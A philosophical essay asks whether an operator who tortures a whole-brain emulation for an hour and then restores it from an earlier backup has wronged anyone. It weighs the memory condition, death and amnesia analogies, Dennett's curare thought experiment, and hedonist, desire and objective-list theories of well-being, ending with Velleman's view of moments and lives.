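# Whether an emulated mind that is made to suffer and then reset has been wronged

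## What is the reset case, and what must be granted to judge it?

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software by scanning it in detail, building a model from the scan and running the model on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Philosophers discuss it partly because an emulation of a person might have a mind like that person's, and partly because an operator can treat software in ways that no living body allows, such as copying it, stopping it, deleting it and restarting it from an old backup. The reset case is a thought experiment in which an operator causes an emulation pain and then restores it from a copy made before the pain. The question is whether the operator has wronged anyone, and if so whom.

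In the standard case, an operator saves a copy of an emulation at 9:00 on an ordinary morning, including whatever it is thinking at that moment. The operator then tortures the emulation until 10:00. It feels what a human being would feel, begs the operator to stop, and forms memories that would otherwise last a lifetime. At 10:00 the operator shuts it down, restarts it from the 9:00 copy, and destroys every record of the hour. At 10:01 the emulation picks up the thought it was having at 9:00. It may notice that the clock has jumped, but a routine pause for maintenance would seem the same to it. The operator still remembers the hour, but we can suppose that the operator never speaks of it or acts on the memory.

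It is hard to believe that nothing terrible happened between 9:00 and 10:00. Yet at 10:01 the usual ways of identifying a victim all fail. The emulation has no injury, no memory of the hour, no nightmares and no complaint, and its life goes on as it would have if the computer had been idle for that hour. Some people conclude that the operator is guilty but has no victim (the no-victim argument). Others find it absurd that, after someone has screamed for an hour, a file operation could make it true that the operator wronged nobody.

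### Emulations, saved states and resets

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adopts a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The survey's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

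The reset case requires an emulation in the strict sense, meaning a program that copies the working of one particular brain closely enough to have that brain's kind of mind and experiences, including its memories. A chatbot that prints screams when someone types a threat raises other questions. Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a program is such an emulation. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected a model of a nematode worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The virtual fly's walking was highly realistic, even though the wiring was modelled on a worm's.

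A saved state is a stored copy of an emulation at one moment, from which an operator can restart it. A run is the emulation's continuous activity from a start to a stop. The emulation need not lose anything when a run stops, because an operator who saves it at that moment can later resume it from the same point. In a reset, the operator instead restarts it from an earlier saved state, and nothing from the stopped run carries over.

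An emulated mind could be made to suffer and then reset as a by-product of ordinary engineering, without any sadism. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that develops an emulation, Emma, around 2080. The staff erase her memory whenever she makes choices they dislike, and also regularly as a precaution, in case she is planning against them. Her performance declines after about a hundred subjective years, so they roll her back to earlier states. For many bureaucratic tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. The company also induces fear and anxiety to train thoughts out of her, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to test whether her goals stay the same.

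Ordinary forgetting removes far less than a reset does. It takes away the memory a person could report, but it can leave unconscious fear, bodily changes and other people's knowledge of the event. Someone bitten by a dog at two, for example, may not remember it at thirty but still tense up whenever a dog comes near. They may also have a scar, and parents who remember the day.

An emulation has no body apart from the one the program models, so an hour of torture affects it only by changing the program's state, though in a good emulation that state would change a great deal. At the full end of the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use, emulations include the growth and pruning of connections between neurons, and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how brain circuits respond. The hour could change what such an emulation fears. Loading the 9:00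 state restores a mind in which none of this damage ever formed, so the operator does not have to find and repair it. This makes the reset a cleaner test than amnesia, where one can always suspect unnoticed damage.

The case comes in three variants, which differ in what survives the hour and in who exists afterwards. The drug variant involves no emulation. Someone gives a living person a drug that blocks new memories, tortures that person for an hour and lets the drug wear off. The same brain and body continue through the whole morning and may retain fears or bodily changes. In the rollback variant, which is the standard case, only one emulation exists, and the operator sets it back to 9:00. In the deleted-copy variant, the operator starts a second run from the 9:00 state, tortures that copy until 10:00 and deletes it. The original carries on with its morning and loses nothing, not even an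 hour of clock time.

The hour of torture feels the same to the emulation that is rolled back and to the copy that is deleted. So anyone who thinks the operator wrongs the copy but not the rolled-back emulation has to explain why it matters that an original was running elsewhere. Deletion may also be a separate wrong. Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive having their memory erased, but they hold that deleting a copy wholesale leaves no remnant of the person, and they list this destruction separately from inflicting suffering.

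### Harm, wronging, victims and blame

To harm someone is to make their life go worse for them. A hiker who slips on wet rock and breaks an ankle has come to harm, even if nobody did anything wrong.

To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them in particular, which gives them a complaint. If a man steams open his flatmate's letters, reads them, reseals them and never mentions it, the flatmate has a complaint against him even if the flatmate's life goes on just as before.

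The victim of an act is the one it wrongs, not someone who merely disapproves of it. If a shopkeeper short-changes a customer, the next person in the queue may be angrier than the customer, but only the customer can ask for the money back.

Culpability means deserving blame for what one did, tried to do or was willing to do. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella from a café stand, meaning to steal it, and finds at home that it is her own. She deserves blame even though she took nothing from anyone. If she had taken a stranger's umbrella by honest mistake, the stranger would be entitled to have it back, but there might be nobody to blame.

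So the no-victim argument is at least coherent, since someone can be blameworthy without there being a victim. Whether it is correct depends partly on how harming someone relates to wronging them. Bradley and Saad assume that harming someone without justification wrongs them, and that there can also be wrongs without harms, as when someone takes an undue moral risk and nothing comes of it. On those assumptions, there are two ways to argue that the standard case has a victim. The first is that the hour made the emulation's life worse, even though the emulation was restored. The second is that the operator breached a duty to the emulation, whatever the hour did to its life. A defender of the no-victim argument has to rebut both. The operator's wickedness does not help either side, because the umbrella thief was culpable too.

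### Whether such an emulation could exist and feel pain

No emulation of the required kind exists. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that no team had simultaneously recorded the activity of more than 90 percent of an animal's individual neurons, and that complete wiring diagrams existed only for small organisms. The largest diagram so far, announced in September 2026 in Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone*, covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The human brain has about 86 billion, and they call modelling it out of reach. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a virtual one that walks, grooms and feeds. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) says that learning, plasticity and internal state are largely missing, so an hour of mistreatment would leave little for a reset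 to undo. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, acknowledges in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". When hobbyists played with the new fly map in September, one Reddit user worried that they were torturing the animal. Mineault (2026) answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. At human scale, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, at 1/120th of real speed and for about five minutes of brain time, but according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan. Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), will be an AI model trained on scans of roughly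 100 people, not a copy of anyone's neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* says the first human brain on a computer is "likely in the next few decades".

In addition to a perfect copy, the reset case requires that the emulation be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that emulation, and that it be in agony between 9:00 and 10:00. If it were not conscious, its screams would be only output, and the operator would injure it no more than a programmer injures a word processor by crashing it. The no-victim argument would then be trivially true, because nobody would have suffered. In its more interesting form, the argument is that somebody did suffer but the operator wronged nobody.

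Many scientists and philosophers doubt that a digital emulation would feel anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, lists the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle among those who think conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all. Integrated information theory gives another reason for doubt. It ties consciousness to the causal structure of a physical system, and in a digital computer the relevant system is the hardware, which may lack the required structure however faithfully the software models a brain. Other theories locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field. *From cacophony to hierarchy*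 (2026) points out that if one of these is right, an ordinary computer is the wrong kind of machine, because engineers design it to suppress stray fields.

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised rather than on what it is made of. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants that if metabolism or cell membranes are part of what consciousness is, a digital copy without them would not be conscious. But defenders of the biological view must then explain what those things contribute, and naming the material does not explain it. Against integrated information theory, the paper holds that a simulation could support experience at the coarser level of its own organisation, whatever the hardware does underneath. That is true only if the theory is wrong to exclude overlapping conscious systems, which the paper leaves open.

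*Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, on the forum LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. This reply works if consciousness is more like addition than like rain, which Seth disputes. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers that Schwitzgebel cites, 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent by 2100, but these forecasts were about AI in general, not copies of brains.

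A doubter can still ask whether the operator would wrong the emulation if it did suffer during the hour. The drug variant needs no assumption about machines, since nobody doubts that a living person can feel pain. Someone who thinks that erased pain has no victim must either say the same of the drugged person or argue that the traces the drug leaves behind make the difference.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) is the early academic treatment of a separate question, how to treat emulations while we doubt whether they can feel. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski credits Sandberg, who has a background in computational neuroscience, with pioneering this branch of ethics. Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals. Under this principle, as BioEdge quotes it, one should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat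 it correspondingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail would be just as cruel. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg called this a "better safe than sorry" strategy, which in a laboratory would mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model. Sandberg also thought it better to assume that human emulations feel and have rights, even if one has doubts.

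This is a sensible policy, and it would forbid what the operator did that morning. But it doesn't resolve the puzzle, because it addresses doubt about whether an emulation feels, and the standard case assumes that it does. Sandberg also suggested that finding out whether software can suffer may require building a human emulation and asking it whether it is in pain. Asking after a reset would not reveal the hour of suffering, because at 10:01 the emulation would truthfully say that it feels fine.

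Sandberg told Live Science that stopping, deleting and restoring emulations "confuses many ethical systems". He described destruction followed by restoration from a backup as a "partial death" that may not seem as bad as ordinary death. The same article leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful experiment on the understanding that a backup will take its place.

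## Why might a reset seem to leave no victim?

If restoring an emulation from a backup is a partial death, as Sandberg suggested, then somebody has partly died. Defenders of the no-victim argument come to a stranger conclusion about the hour of torture. In steps, their argument goes like this:

1. If the torture wronged anyone, it wronged the emulation.
2. Someone is a victim of an act only if they, or someone continuous with them, can later remember it.
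3. After a complete reset, neither the emulation nor anyone continuous with it can remember the hour.
4. So the torture wronged nobody.
5. Someone who tortures on purpose deserves blame, whether or not there is a victim.
6. So the operator is guilty, although the torture had no victim.

Most of this is hard to dispute. Only the operator knows about the hour, so nobody else is an obvious victim, and the loss of memory is part of the standard case. The umbrella thief example suggests that people can deserve blame without a victim. The controversial claim is that a victim must later be able to remember the act (the memory condition). "Continuous" here means psychologically continuous, or linked over time by an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character. The condition therefore covers an old woman who remembers a beating she took at six, however much she has changed since.

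### The case for the memory condition

After the reset, the emulation is in the same state at 10:01 as if it had spent the hour idle. All it has lost is an hour it could have spent on something pleasant. In Metus (2012), *Expected utility and utility after time*, a discussion of erased pain on LessWrong, a commenter called Morendil treated this lost opportunity as the only loss. Morendil wrote that if someone restores you from a backup, the deleted pain does not count from the perspective of the "remembering self", the self that looks back over its life. But the emulation would have lost the same opportunity during a maintenance pause, which nobody would call torture. So if lost time is the only loss, the emulation lost nothing more by being tortured than it would have by being paused.

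Nobody else is worse off either. The emulation's friends have the same friend they had at 9:00, and no second copy is suffering somewhere. Another commenter, Shmi, cared most about the final outcome, and so would accept a period in hell followed by amnesia and a fortune. Shmi offered this only as a personal preference and refused to choose for other people, so it is not a claim about whether a reset leaves a victim.

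A reset also leaves nobody to complain. Suppose someone filmed the torture and showed the emulation the tape after the reset. A participant in *If you can't remember it then it didn't matter?*, a Straight Dope message board thread, granted that the emulation would then have a right to resent what happened, but asked what would be left of that right if nobody had made a tape. In the standard case there is no tape, so the emulation will never have anything to resent.

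Finally, if memory is what makes someone the same person over time, the one who begged at 9:59 is not the one who woke at 10:00. Pentashagon, also in the LessWrong discussion, said that the tortured self and the enriched self are not the same person, because the first gets none of the money and the second gets none of the torture.

The argument that a reset leaves no victim is strongest in a form that doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity. If the restored emulation is the one who suffered, it is now unaffected, and if it is not, the sufferer no longer exists. Either way, after the reset, nobody's life is going worse because of what the operator did.

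### Who has held it

People have discussed this view for longer on message boards than in journals. In 2002 a correspondent named Hal considered the idea that forgotten experiences "don't count", rejected it, and doubted that anyone would argue for it. Lee Corbin (2002), in *RE: The Clock/Torture Experiment*, replied that Jef Albright, another member of their mailing list, seemed to be arguing for it. Corbin agreed with Hal. He wrote that one can look back over a life from a "God's eye view" and see where it went well and where it went badly, and that one should try to have fewer of the bad places, whether or not they are remembered.

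The Straight Dope thread *If you can't remember it then it didn't matter?* comes closest to the full argument. Its opening post describes an earlier discussion about torturing a conscious artificial being and then wiping its memory. Most people in that discussion had agreed that this was wrong because of what it did to the torturer, a kind of "negative karma", but that for the being it might as well not have happened. The poster was not persuaded, because a later wipe does not help the being while it is suffering. Later in the thread, someone applied the majority's view to a brain emulation whose keepers do horrible things to it and then reset it. This participant wrote "But there is no victim!", while accepting that the suffering happened and brings moral shame on those who caused it.

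Bradley and Saad disagree. They list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs their emulation, Emma, and do not treat the memory erasures as an excuse. But they rely on ordinary moral judgments about how one may treat a person. The no-victim argument calls those judgments into question, so its defenders will want a further reason to think that Emma is wronged.

### No victim now, or no victim ever

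The weak reading of "there is no victim" is that someone was a victim while the emulation suffered, but no victim remains after the reset. The strong reading is that the operator never wronged anyone, even while the emulation was suffering.

The weak reading is also true of some murders. If a man kills everyone in an isolated village, and none of them had friends or relatives elsewhere, nobody is left who is worse off or who can complain. The murders still had victims, even though those victims are dead. If the sufferer stopped existing at 10:00, the weak reading is true of the reset in the same way. If the restored emulation is the one who suffered, even the weak reading may be false, because the victim still exists but doesn't know about the suffering.

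So a defender who wants a surprising conclusion needs the strong reading. But most of the support for the memory condition concerns the emulation's state at 10:01, when it is unharmed and uncomplaining. That is evidence about whether there is a victim at 10:01. It would show that there never was a victim only if being a victim at 9:30 depended on how things stand at 10:01, which is what the memory condition claims.

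The appeal to identity is weaker, because anyone who says that the sufferer is not the one who remains has accepted that someone else suffered. In *Versed, the Persistence of Memory, and Assault*, a thread about a sedative that blocks memory, one participant reasoned that a person just is their continuity, and so did not really suffer during an operation they forgot. The participant added that a temporary but fully conscious person did suffer, and that the doctors then erased that person for everyone's convenience. Pentashagon similarly compared Metus's hell with amnesia to making a copy, torturing it and destroying it so that someone else collected the money, and wanted no part in it. By this reasoning, the reset does have a victim, though it is someone other than the restored emulation.

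The strong reading owes some of its appeal to a confusion between what happened and what anyone can find out. The participant who wrote "there is no victim" went on to imagine a burglar who breaks into a house, takes nothing, leaves no trace and then dies of a heart attack. Perhaps nobody could establish that this crime occurred, but the standard case stipulates that the torture took place, even though no evidence of it remains at 10:01. The burglary also leaves out the suffering that makes the reset case hard, since the householder feels nothing during the break-in. A closer comparison would be a burglar who hurts the householder for an hour and then gives them a drug that makes them forget it.

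If someone travelled back in time to 8:59 and stopped the operator, the emulation would never suffer, and there would be no victim. In *If you can't remember it then it didn't matter?*, a participant says that a perfect amnesia drug begins to approach the power to change the past, which Aristotle denied even to God. But a reset changes only the effects of the past, so the emulation still suffered.

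### Torture followed by death

Death erases memory as completely as a reset does. Suppose a jailer plans to kill two prisoners painlessly at 10:00. The jailer tortures one for the last hour and keeps the other in a coma. By 10:01 neither can remember anything, so the memory condition implies that the torture had no victim. Yet a prisoner who heard of the two plans at 8:00 would beg to be the one in the coma.

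Worse still, the condition taken literally implies that murder has no victim, since nobody can remember being dead. A defender can fix this by saying that someone is a victim only if an act makes their later life worse or takes it away. Both prisoners are then victims of the killing, but it takes the same future from each, so the tortured prisoner still has no additional complaint under the revised condition. That condition would also make it pointless to be kind to condemned people for their sake. One Straight Dope participant noted that we give people a last meal and a cigarette before an execution, when we could kick and insult them and end up with the same result.

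A real doctor has defended the memory condition against this comparison. In *Iatrogenic Torture* (2008), the philosopher Joel Marks describes discussing minor surgery with a doctor who offered a sedative for a painful injection. Patients sometimes shout when the needle goes in, the doctor said, but "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen." Marks replied that no pain in life would then really matter, because we will not remember any of it after we die. The doctor answered that only a living person can either remember something or fail to remember it.

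The doctor's answer limits the memory condition to survivors, so the tortured prisoner can be a victim after all. But if the sufferer stopped existing at 10:00, as the appeal to identity implies, then the sufferer is not a survivor and the condition does not apply. Nor does it apply to the deleted copy. The answer helps the operator only if the restored emulation is the one who suffered, and then it implies that survival cancels a wrong that would have remained if the sufferer had died. Suppose the jailer kills the tortured prisoner at 10:00 and brings the prisoner back at 10:05 from a backup made at 9:00. Bringing the prisoner back goes a long way towards making up for the killing, but it is much harder to see how it makes up for the torture.

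A bolder defender will accept that the torture did not add to the wrong done to the prisoner. On this view, it seems worse only because it shows the jailer to be crueller, and so more to blame. A case without a jailer tests this explanation. Two hospital patients with the same disease will die at 10:00, one in agony and the other in a coma. Nobody is cruel or to blame, but a nurse with one dose of morphine would give it to the patient in agony, for that patient's sake, even though the patient will remember neither the pain nor the relief. If pain in the last hour of life matters to the one who feels it, the jailer's cruelty can't be all that was wrong with the torture. A defender could still claim that the pain is bad without being bad *for* the patient, but that claim needs a theory of well-being to support it and is hard to reconcile with the nurse's reason for giving the morphine.

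### Whether the reset can settle what happened at 9:30

The other objection is that, on the strong reading, whether the operator is wronging anyone at 9:30 depends on what happens later. At 9:30 the emulation is begging the operator to stop, and the operator has not yet decided whether to reset it. Whether anyone is being wronged could then depend on a coin the operator tosses at 10:00, or on whether the disk holding the 9:00 copy turns out to be faulty.

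Suppose a colleague walks in at 9:30 and can stop the torture. If she stops it and lets the emulation keep its memories, it will remember half an hour of torture, and so will have been a victim. If she lets the operator finish and reset the emulation, there will never have been a victim. So a colleague who wants nobody to be a victim has a reason to let the torture continue for another half hour. She could do better by resetting the emulation at once, but the strong reading gives her no reason, on the emulation's behalf, to hurry.

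If the complaint is only about timing, defenders have a good reply. Some facts about a life are settled only later. Whether a gunshot at noon was fatal depends on whether the person dies that evening. Whether a scientist wasted ten years on a theory may depend on an experiment that someone else does after the scientist retires. In each case, the later event makes a description of the earlier one true without changing the past. Being a victim may work the same way. If so, a coin toss at 10:00 can, without contradiction, settle whether the emulation was a victim at 9:30.

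The reply shows that the strong reading is coherent, but not that it is right. In each example, something was already settled at the time. The bullet hit someone at noon, whatever happened in the evening, and that person had a complaint against the gunman before anyone knew whether the wound would be fatal. Likewise, the emulation was in agony at 9:30. The defender has to explain why being wronged depends on later events, as the wound's being fatal does, rather than being settled at the time, as the wound itself was.

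The best available explanation is probably that some duties fall due later. If I promise to repay a loan by Friday, I haven't broken my promise if I still owe the money on Wednesday. Perhaps the operator's duty is to make sure nobody is left remembering an hour of torture, and the reset fulfills that duty in time. But repaying a loan returns what the borrower took, whereas the reset returns the emulation to its earlier state without replacing the hour of torture with a painless one. The emulation also never agreed to let the operator fulfill the duty later. At 9:30 it was asking the operator to stop, and if the operator had a duty to stop, that duty was due then.

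The word "later" in the memory condition raises another difficulty. At 9:45 the emulation remembers what the operator did to it at 9:30. If that is enough to meet the condition, the standard case has a victim, so a defender of the condition has to discount any memory that is about to disappear. Suppose the operator waits a week before the reset, and the emulation spends the week remembering the torture and asking for justice. The reset erases that week too, so the defender must say that it made no difference. The same problem arises if a man remembers a mugging for thirty years and then loses the memory to dementia. If only lasting memories count, the mugger never wronged him, but if thirty years of remembering are enough, the defender has to explain why a week or fifteen minutes is not. It is hard to think of a cut-off that is not arbitrary.

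The memory condition is therefore consistent, but few people could accept it in ordinary cases. It would need a theory that unremembered suffering is not bad for the sufferer, or that our duties to people concern only lasting effects.

### An offer of money after the torture

A puzzle from online discussions of forgotten torture seems to help the defender. A being that predicts choices extremely well offers a woman a huge sum of money. It tells her that earlier that day it predicted whether she would take the money. If it predicted that she would, it tortured her for what felt like a hundred years and then erased her memory of the torture. If it predicted that she would refuse, it did nothing.

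Taking the money is tempting because her choice cannot change what the being has already done. If it tortured her, refusing would not undo the torture and would leave her poor. If it did not, she would gain a fortune without having been tortured. She feels fine either way. One might infer that a hundred years of torture do not matter once the memory has gone.

That inference fails because the reasoning relies only on the fact that she cannot now prevent the torture, so it works however much the torture mattered. Suppose the being had left her with the memory of every year of it and then offered her the money. She would still do better to take it, and nobody would think she was admitting that the torture had been unimportant. Someone else might take an unlimited sum because of all the good it could do but refuse a million, which would show that they put a high price on the torture.

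The puzzle has the same form as Newcomb's problem in decision theory, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. Some people think you should base your choice on what it can still cause, which favours taking the money. Others think you should make the choice you would be happiest to learn you had made. They may refuse the money, because taking it is strong evidence that the torture took place. So a person's answer may reflect their view of rational choice more than their view of forgotten pain.

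One would have to ask the woman the day before to find out what she thinks of forgotten pain. If she thinks that erased torture does not matter, she will hope the being finds that she would take the money. If she thinks it does matter, she will hope it finds that she would refuse, even if she also believes that by the afternoon she would gain by accepting. Metus's version puts the choice before the pain. One option is two slaps in the face, with one cent more than enough money to make up for them. The other is a finite stretch of hell, followed by amnesia and a fortune that would not quite make up for the hell if one remembered it. Shmi chose the hell, whereas Pentashagon would have taken the slaps even without the money. Metus had suggested picking whichever option makes one's future self feel best, and DanielLC asked, "Which future self?" The selves in hell are also in the future, and they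 will feel much worse.

Someone can consistently refuse the hell beforehand and take the money afterwards. They care about what they still have to live through, including the parts they will forget, and they can do nothing about what is over. Most of us treat a painful trip to the dentist the same way, even though we remember it. Taking the money also does not excuse the torturer, just as accepting a settlement from someone who injured you does not mean agreeing that there was no injury.

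## Is pain bad for someone who will never remember it?

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a drug that works much like a reset, an idea he based on a real medical error. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic. Their patients lay still through major surgery, and when the paralysis wore off they complained that they had felt every cut. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children. Eventually another doctor took curare as a test and confirmed that it does not relieve pain.

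Dennett imagined doctors operating on a patient who had been given curare, which paralyses without relieving pain, and an amnestic, a drug that has no effect for some hours and then erases all memory of them. During the operation the patient would be in agony and know it, but could not tell anyone. Afterwards the patient would remember nothing, and could not tell from memory whether the hospital had used a real anaesthetic.

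Dennett used this mixture of curare and an amnestic to show that silence during an operation and a lack of complaints afterwards do not prove that the patient felt nothing. Anaesthetists also give paralysing drugs and drugs that impair memory, so he asked how ordinary anaesthesia differs from the mixture. In the version of the article in *Brainstorms* (1981), he answered that general anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation, a part of the brainstem that arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex, but they die out before the brain has finished interpreting them. Dennett took that interpretation to be normally necessary for pain, and the mixture would not prevent it.

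Dennett thought most people would intuitively reject the mixture as a substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer. Some people told him they would accept it, and he blamed the influence of logical behaviourism, the view that being in pain is, roughly, being disposed to behave as if one were in pain.

Dennett imagined an amnestic that would leave a patient's pain intact during surgery and erase the memory of it afterward. He knew of no drug that did exactly this, but resetting an emulated mind does. The operator also doesn't need curare, which paralyzes the patient in Dennett's example, because nobody else is there to hear the emulated mind scream.

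But the mixture shows only that the pain occurs. Someone could accept that and still doubt that the pain is bad for a patient who has forgotten it. A discussion on the blog Conscious Entities (2013) includes the argument that a forgotten pain makes no difference worth worrying about, which is like the earlier argument about the emulation's unchanged state at 10:01. Theories of well-being, which are accounts of what makes a life good or bad for the person living it, address whether a difference in someone's past can be bad for them.

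### What theories of well-being imply

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for us in itself and pain the only thing bad. The emulation's pain feels the same whether or not the emulation will remember it, so for a hedonist it is just as bad. On this view, memory matters only because it can cause more pain, such as nightmares.

If a hedonist defends the memory condition by saying that an unpleasant experience counts only if one remembers it later, it follows that no unpleasant experience ever counts. Remembering torture is itself an unpleasant experience, so it too would count only if one later remembered it, and so on. Everyone's last memory goes unremembered, so it wouldn't count, and neither would any of the experiences before it.

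It is also unclear what remembering a pain involves. The philosopher Barbara Montero claims that we cannot recall how pain feels, even when we know that, say, a broken arm hurt. *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia* objects that she sets the standard very high, since someone could vividly recall other aspects of a pain without re-experiencing the basic "ouch" she has in mind. If Montero is right, though, people forget how nearly all their pains felt, including those that nobody would call harmless.

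Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. The emulation wants the pain to stop, but the pain continues. Hawkins notes in *Subjectivists Should Say* that philosophers who say pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it generally mean that the sufferer dislikes how it feels while feeling it. If so, everything that makes the pain bad is already present at 9:30, and a reset at 10:00 doesn't change that.

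Other desire theorists give more weight to what people want for their lives as a whole. Most of us want never to be tortured, as well as never to remember it. The restored emulation presumably still wants this at 10:01, unaware that the desire has already been frustrated. This version gives a different result for someone like Shmi, who chose the forgotten hell and the fortune, and whose wishes before and afterwards might be perfectly satisfied. But during the hell Shmi would want to get out. A desire theorist who concludes that nothing bad happened to Shmi has to ignore the strongest desire Shmi ever had, at the only time when it was urgent. That is odd because desire theorists, as Hawkins understands them, are committed above all to the idea that what is good or bad for you cannot contradict your own attitudes.

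The no-victim argument is easier to defend on objective-list theories, which hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. If the theory counts pain as bad because of how it feels, the hour is bad for the emulation. If it counts only goods and their loss, the hour may do the emulation very little harm, because the reset puts its friendships and knowledge back as they were at 9:00. Hawkins reads the philosopher Richard Kraut as denying that pain is ever bad in itself, and finds it hard to see how anyone could seriously doubt that it sometimes is. Kraut's position also gives memory no special role, since remembered pain wouldn't be bad in itself either, and someone who remembers being in agony but is untroubled by it would have lost nothing.

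An objective theorist could instead point to what the emulation cannot do during the hour. Jennifer Corns, whose view Brady discusses in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, holds that suffering is a significant disruption of someone's agency, and pain can disrupt it by taking over the mind completely. But an hour's maintenance pause would also keep the emulation from thinking or acting. Torture is so much worse than a pause mainly because of how it feels, so an objective list that leaves out feeling misses most of the difference.

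Hawkins combines elements of these theories, holding that pain is bad because of how it feels, unless the person likes, enjoys or values it. Ben Bramble suggests another exception in *Passé Pains*, for pains that have become "just more of the same". Neither exception applies to an emulation that is begging the operator to stop an hour of pain unlike any it remembers.

### What erasure saves

Suppose the hour of torture is worth −50 to the emulation and the rest of its life is worth +100. Remembering the torture would subtract another 20, through nightmares and loss of trust. The totals are as follows.

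| What happens | Rest of life | Hour of torture | Memory of it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No torture | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Torture, then memory | 100 | −50 | −20 | 30 |
| Torture, then reset | 100 | −50 | 0 | 50 |

Resetting an emulated mind after an hour of pain prevents the harm of remembering the pain, but it does not remove the harm of the hour itself. To claim that it does, one would have to show that the hour was bad only because of the memory.

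Psychologists and doctors make the same division. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a primary experience, such as living through a painful operation, from the secondary experiences of dreading it beforehand and remembering it afterwards. Each can be pleasant or unpleasant in its own right. *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (Salis and Brenna, 2022) asks why a patient who is certain to forget an operation should also have pain relief. Part of the answer is that untreated injury can slow healing and lead to chronic pain. But Salis and Brenna also hold that feeling pain and remembering it can each harm a patient, and that painkillers treat the first harm and amnestics the second. In the example, an amnestic would raise the total from 30 to 50, while a perfect painkiller would raise it to 100, because there would be no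 pain to remember.

Salis and Brenna add that pain is harmful only above some threshold, which varies with the person and the circumstances. A forgotten pinprick might then be harmless, but an hour of torture hardly would be.

The figures are invented, and the memory of torture could easily be worse than the torture. If the memory lowered the value of the emulation's life by 200 instead of 20, that life would be worth −150 with the memory and still 50 without it. The reset would then prevent four-fifths of the harm, which may be why it can seem to prevent all of it.

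The sum assumes that the hour is part of the restored emulation's life. If it belongs to someone else, who stopped existing at 10:00, then the emulation's life is worth 100 and the −50 falls on that person. The sum also assumes that the value of a life is the total value of its parts, which some philosophers deny.

### Velleman on moments and lives

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins in deprivation and climbs through struggle to success and a peaceful old age. The other begins in bliss and declines into misery. Even if every moment in one life were matched by an equally good moment in the other, so that the sums were equal, most people would think the improving life is better. If a life were worth the sum of its moments, that judgment would be wrong. A happy childhood would also guarantee a minimum value for the whole life, whatever came later, and we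 do not read biographies that way.

Velleman thinks an event's contribution to a life depends partly on its place in the story, and not simply on how late it comes. A politician who wins office after years out of power has made those years worthwhile. If the same politician had won the lottery and retired, the years would have been pointless, even if the money brought just as much happiness. Ten bad years of marriage can likewise become the foundation of a happy one, or be wasted if the couple divorce and marry other people. Velleman concludes that no formula applied to the good and bad of each moment can give the value of a life, even if it gives extra weight to certain ages.

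This might seem to rescue the no-victim argument. After the reset, the emulation's friendships and projects continue from where they were at 9:00, and no later event in its life depends on the hour of torture. Perhaps, then, the hour is not part of the life's story, and we cannot simply subtract 50 from the life's value.

But Velleman also thinks people have two separate sets of interests, one in having a good life and one in being well off at particular moments. He calls the good that something does you now "an autonomous mode of value". People live one moment at a time and also care about their lives as a whole, so neither point of view overrules the other. On this view there are two ways to harm someone, and the operator has certainly harmed the emulation in one of them, by making it badly off at 9:30.

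The reset at 10:00 comes after the suffering, so it also cannot change how badly off the emulated mind was at the time. Velleman allows that later events can alter what a misfortune means for a life, but not how badly off the person was when it happened. We might say that a happy adulthood made up for a wretched youth, but not that it made the youth any less wretched.

According to Velleman, a misfortune can stop spoiling a life story if the person learns from it or builds on it. The emulation cannot do either with an hour it knows nothing about. One could argue that the reset therefore makes the hour a permanent loss, or that an hour without consequences is not part of the story at all. Velleman's examples do not settle this, because his characters all remember their misfortunes.

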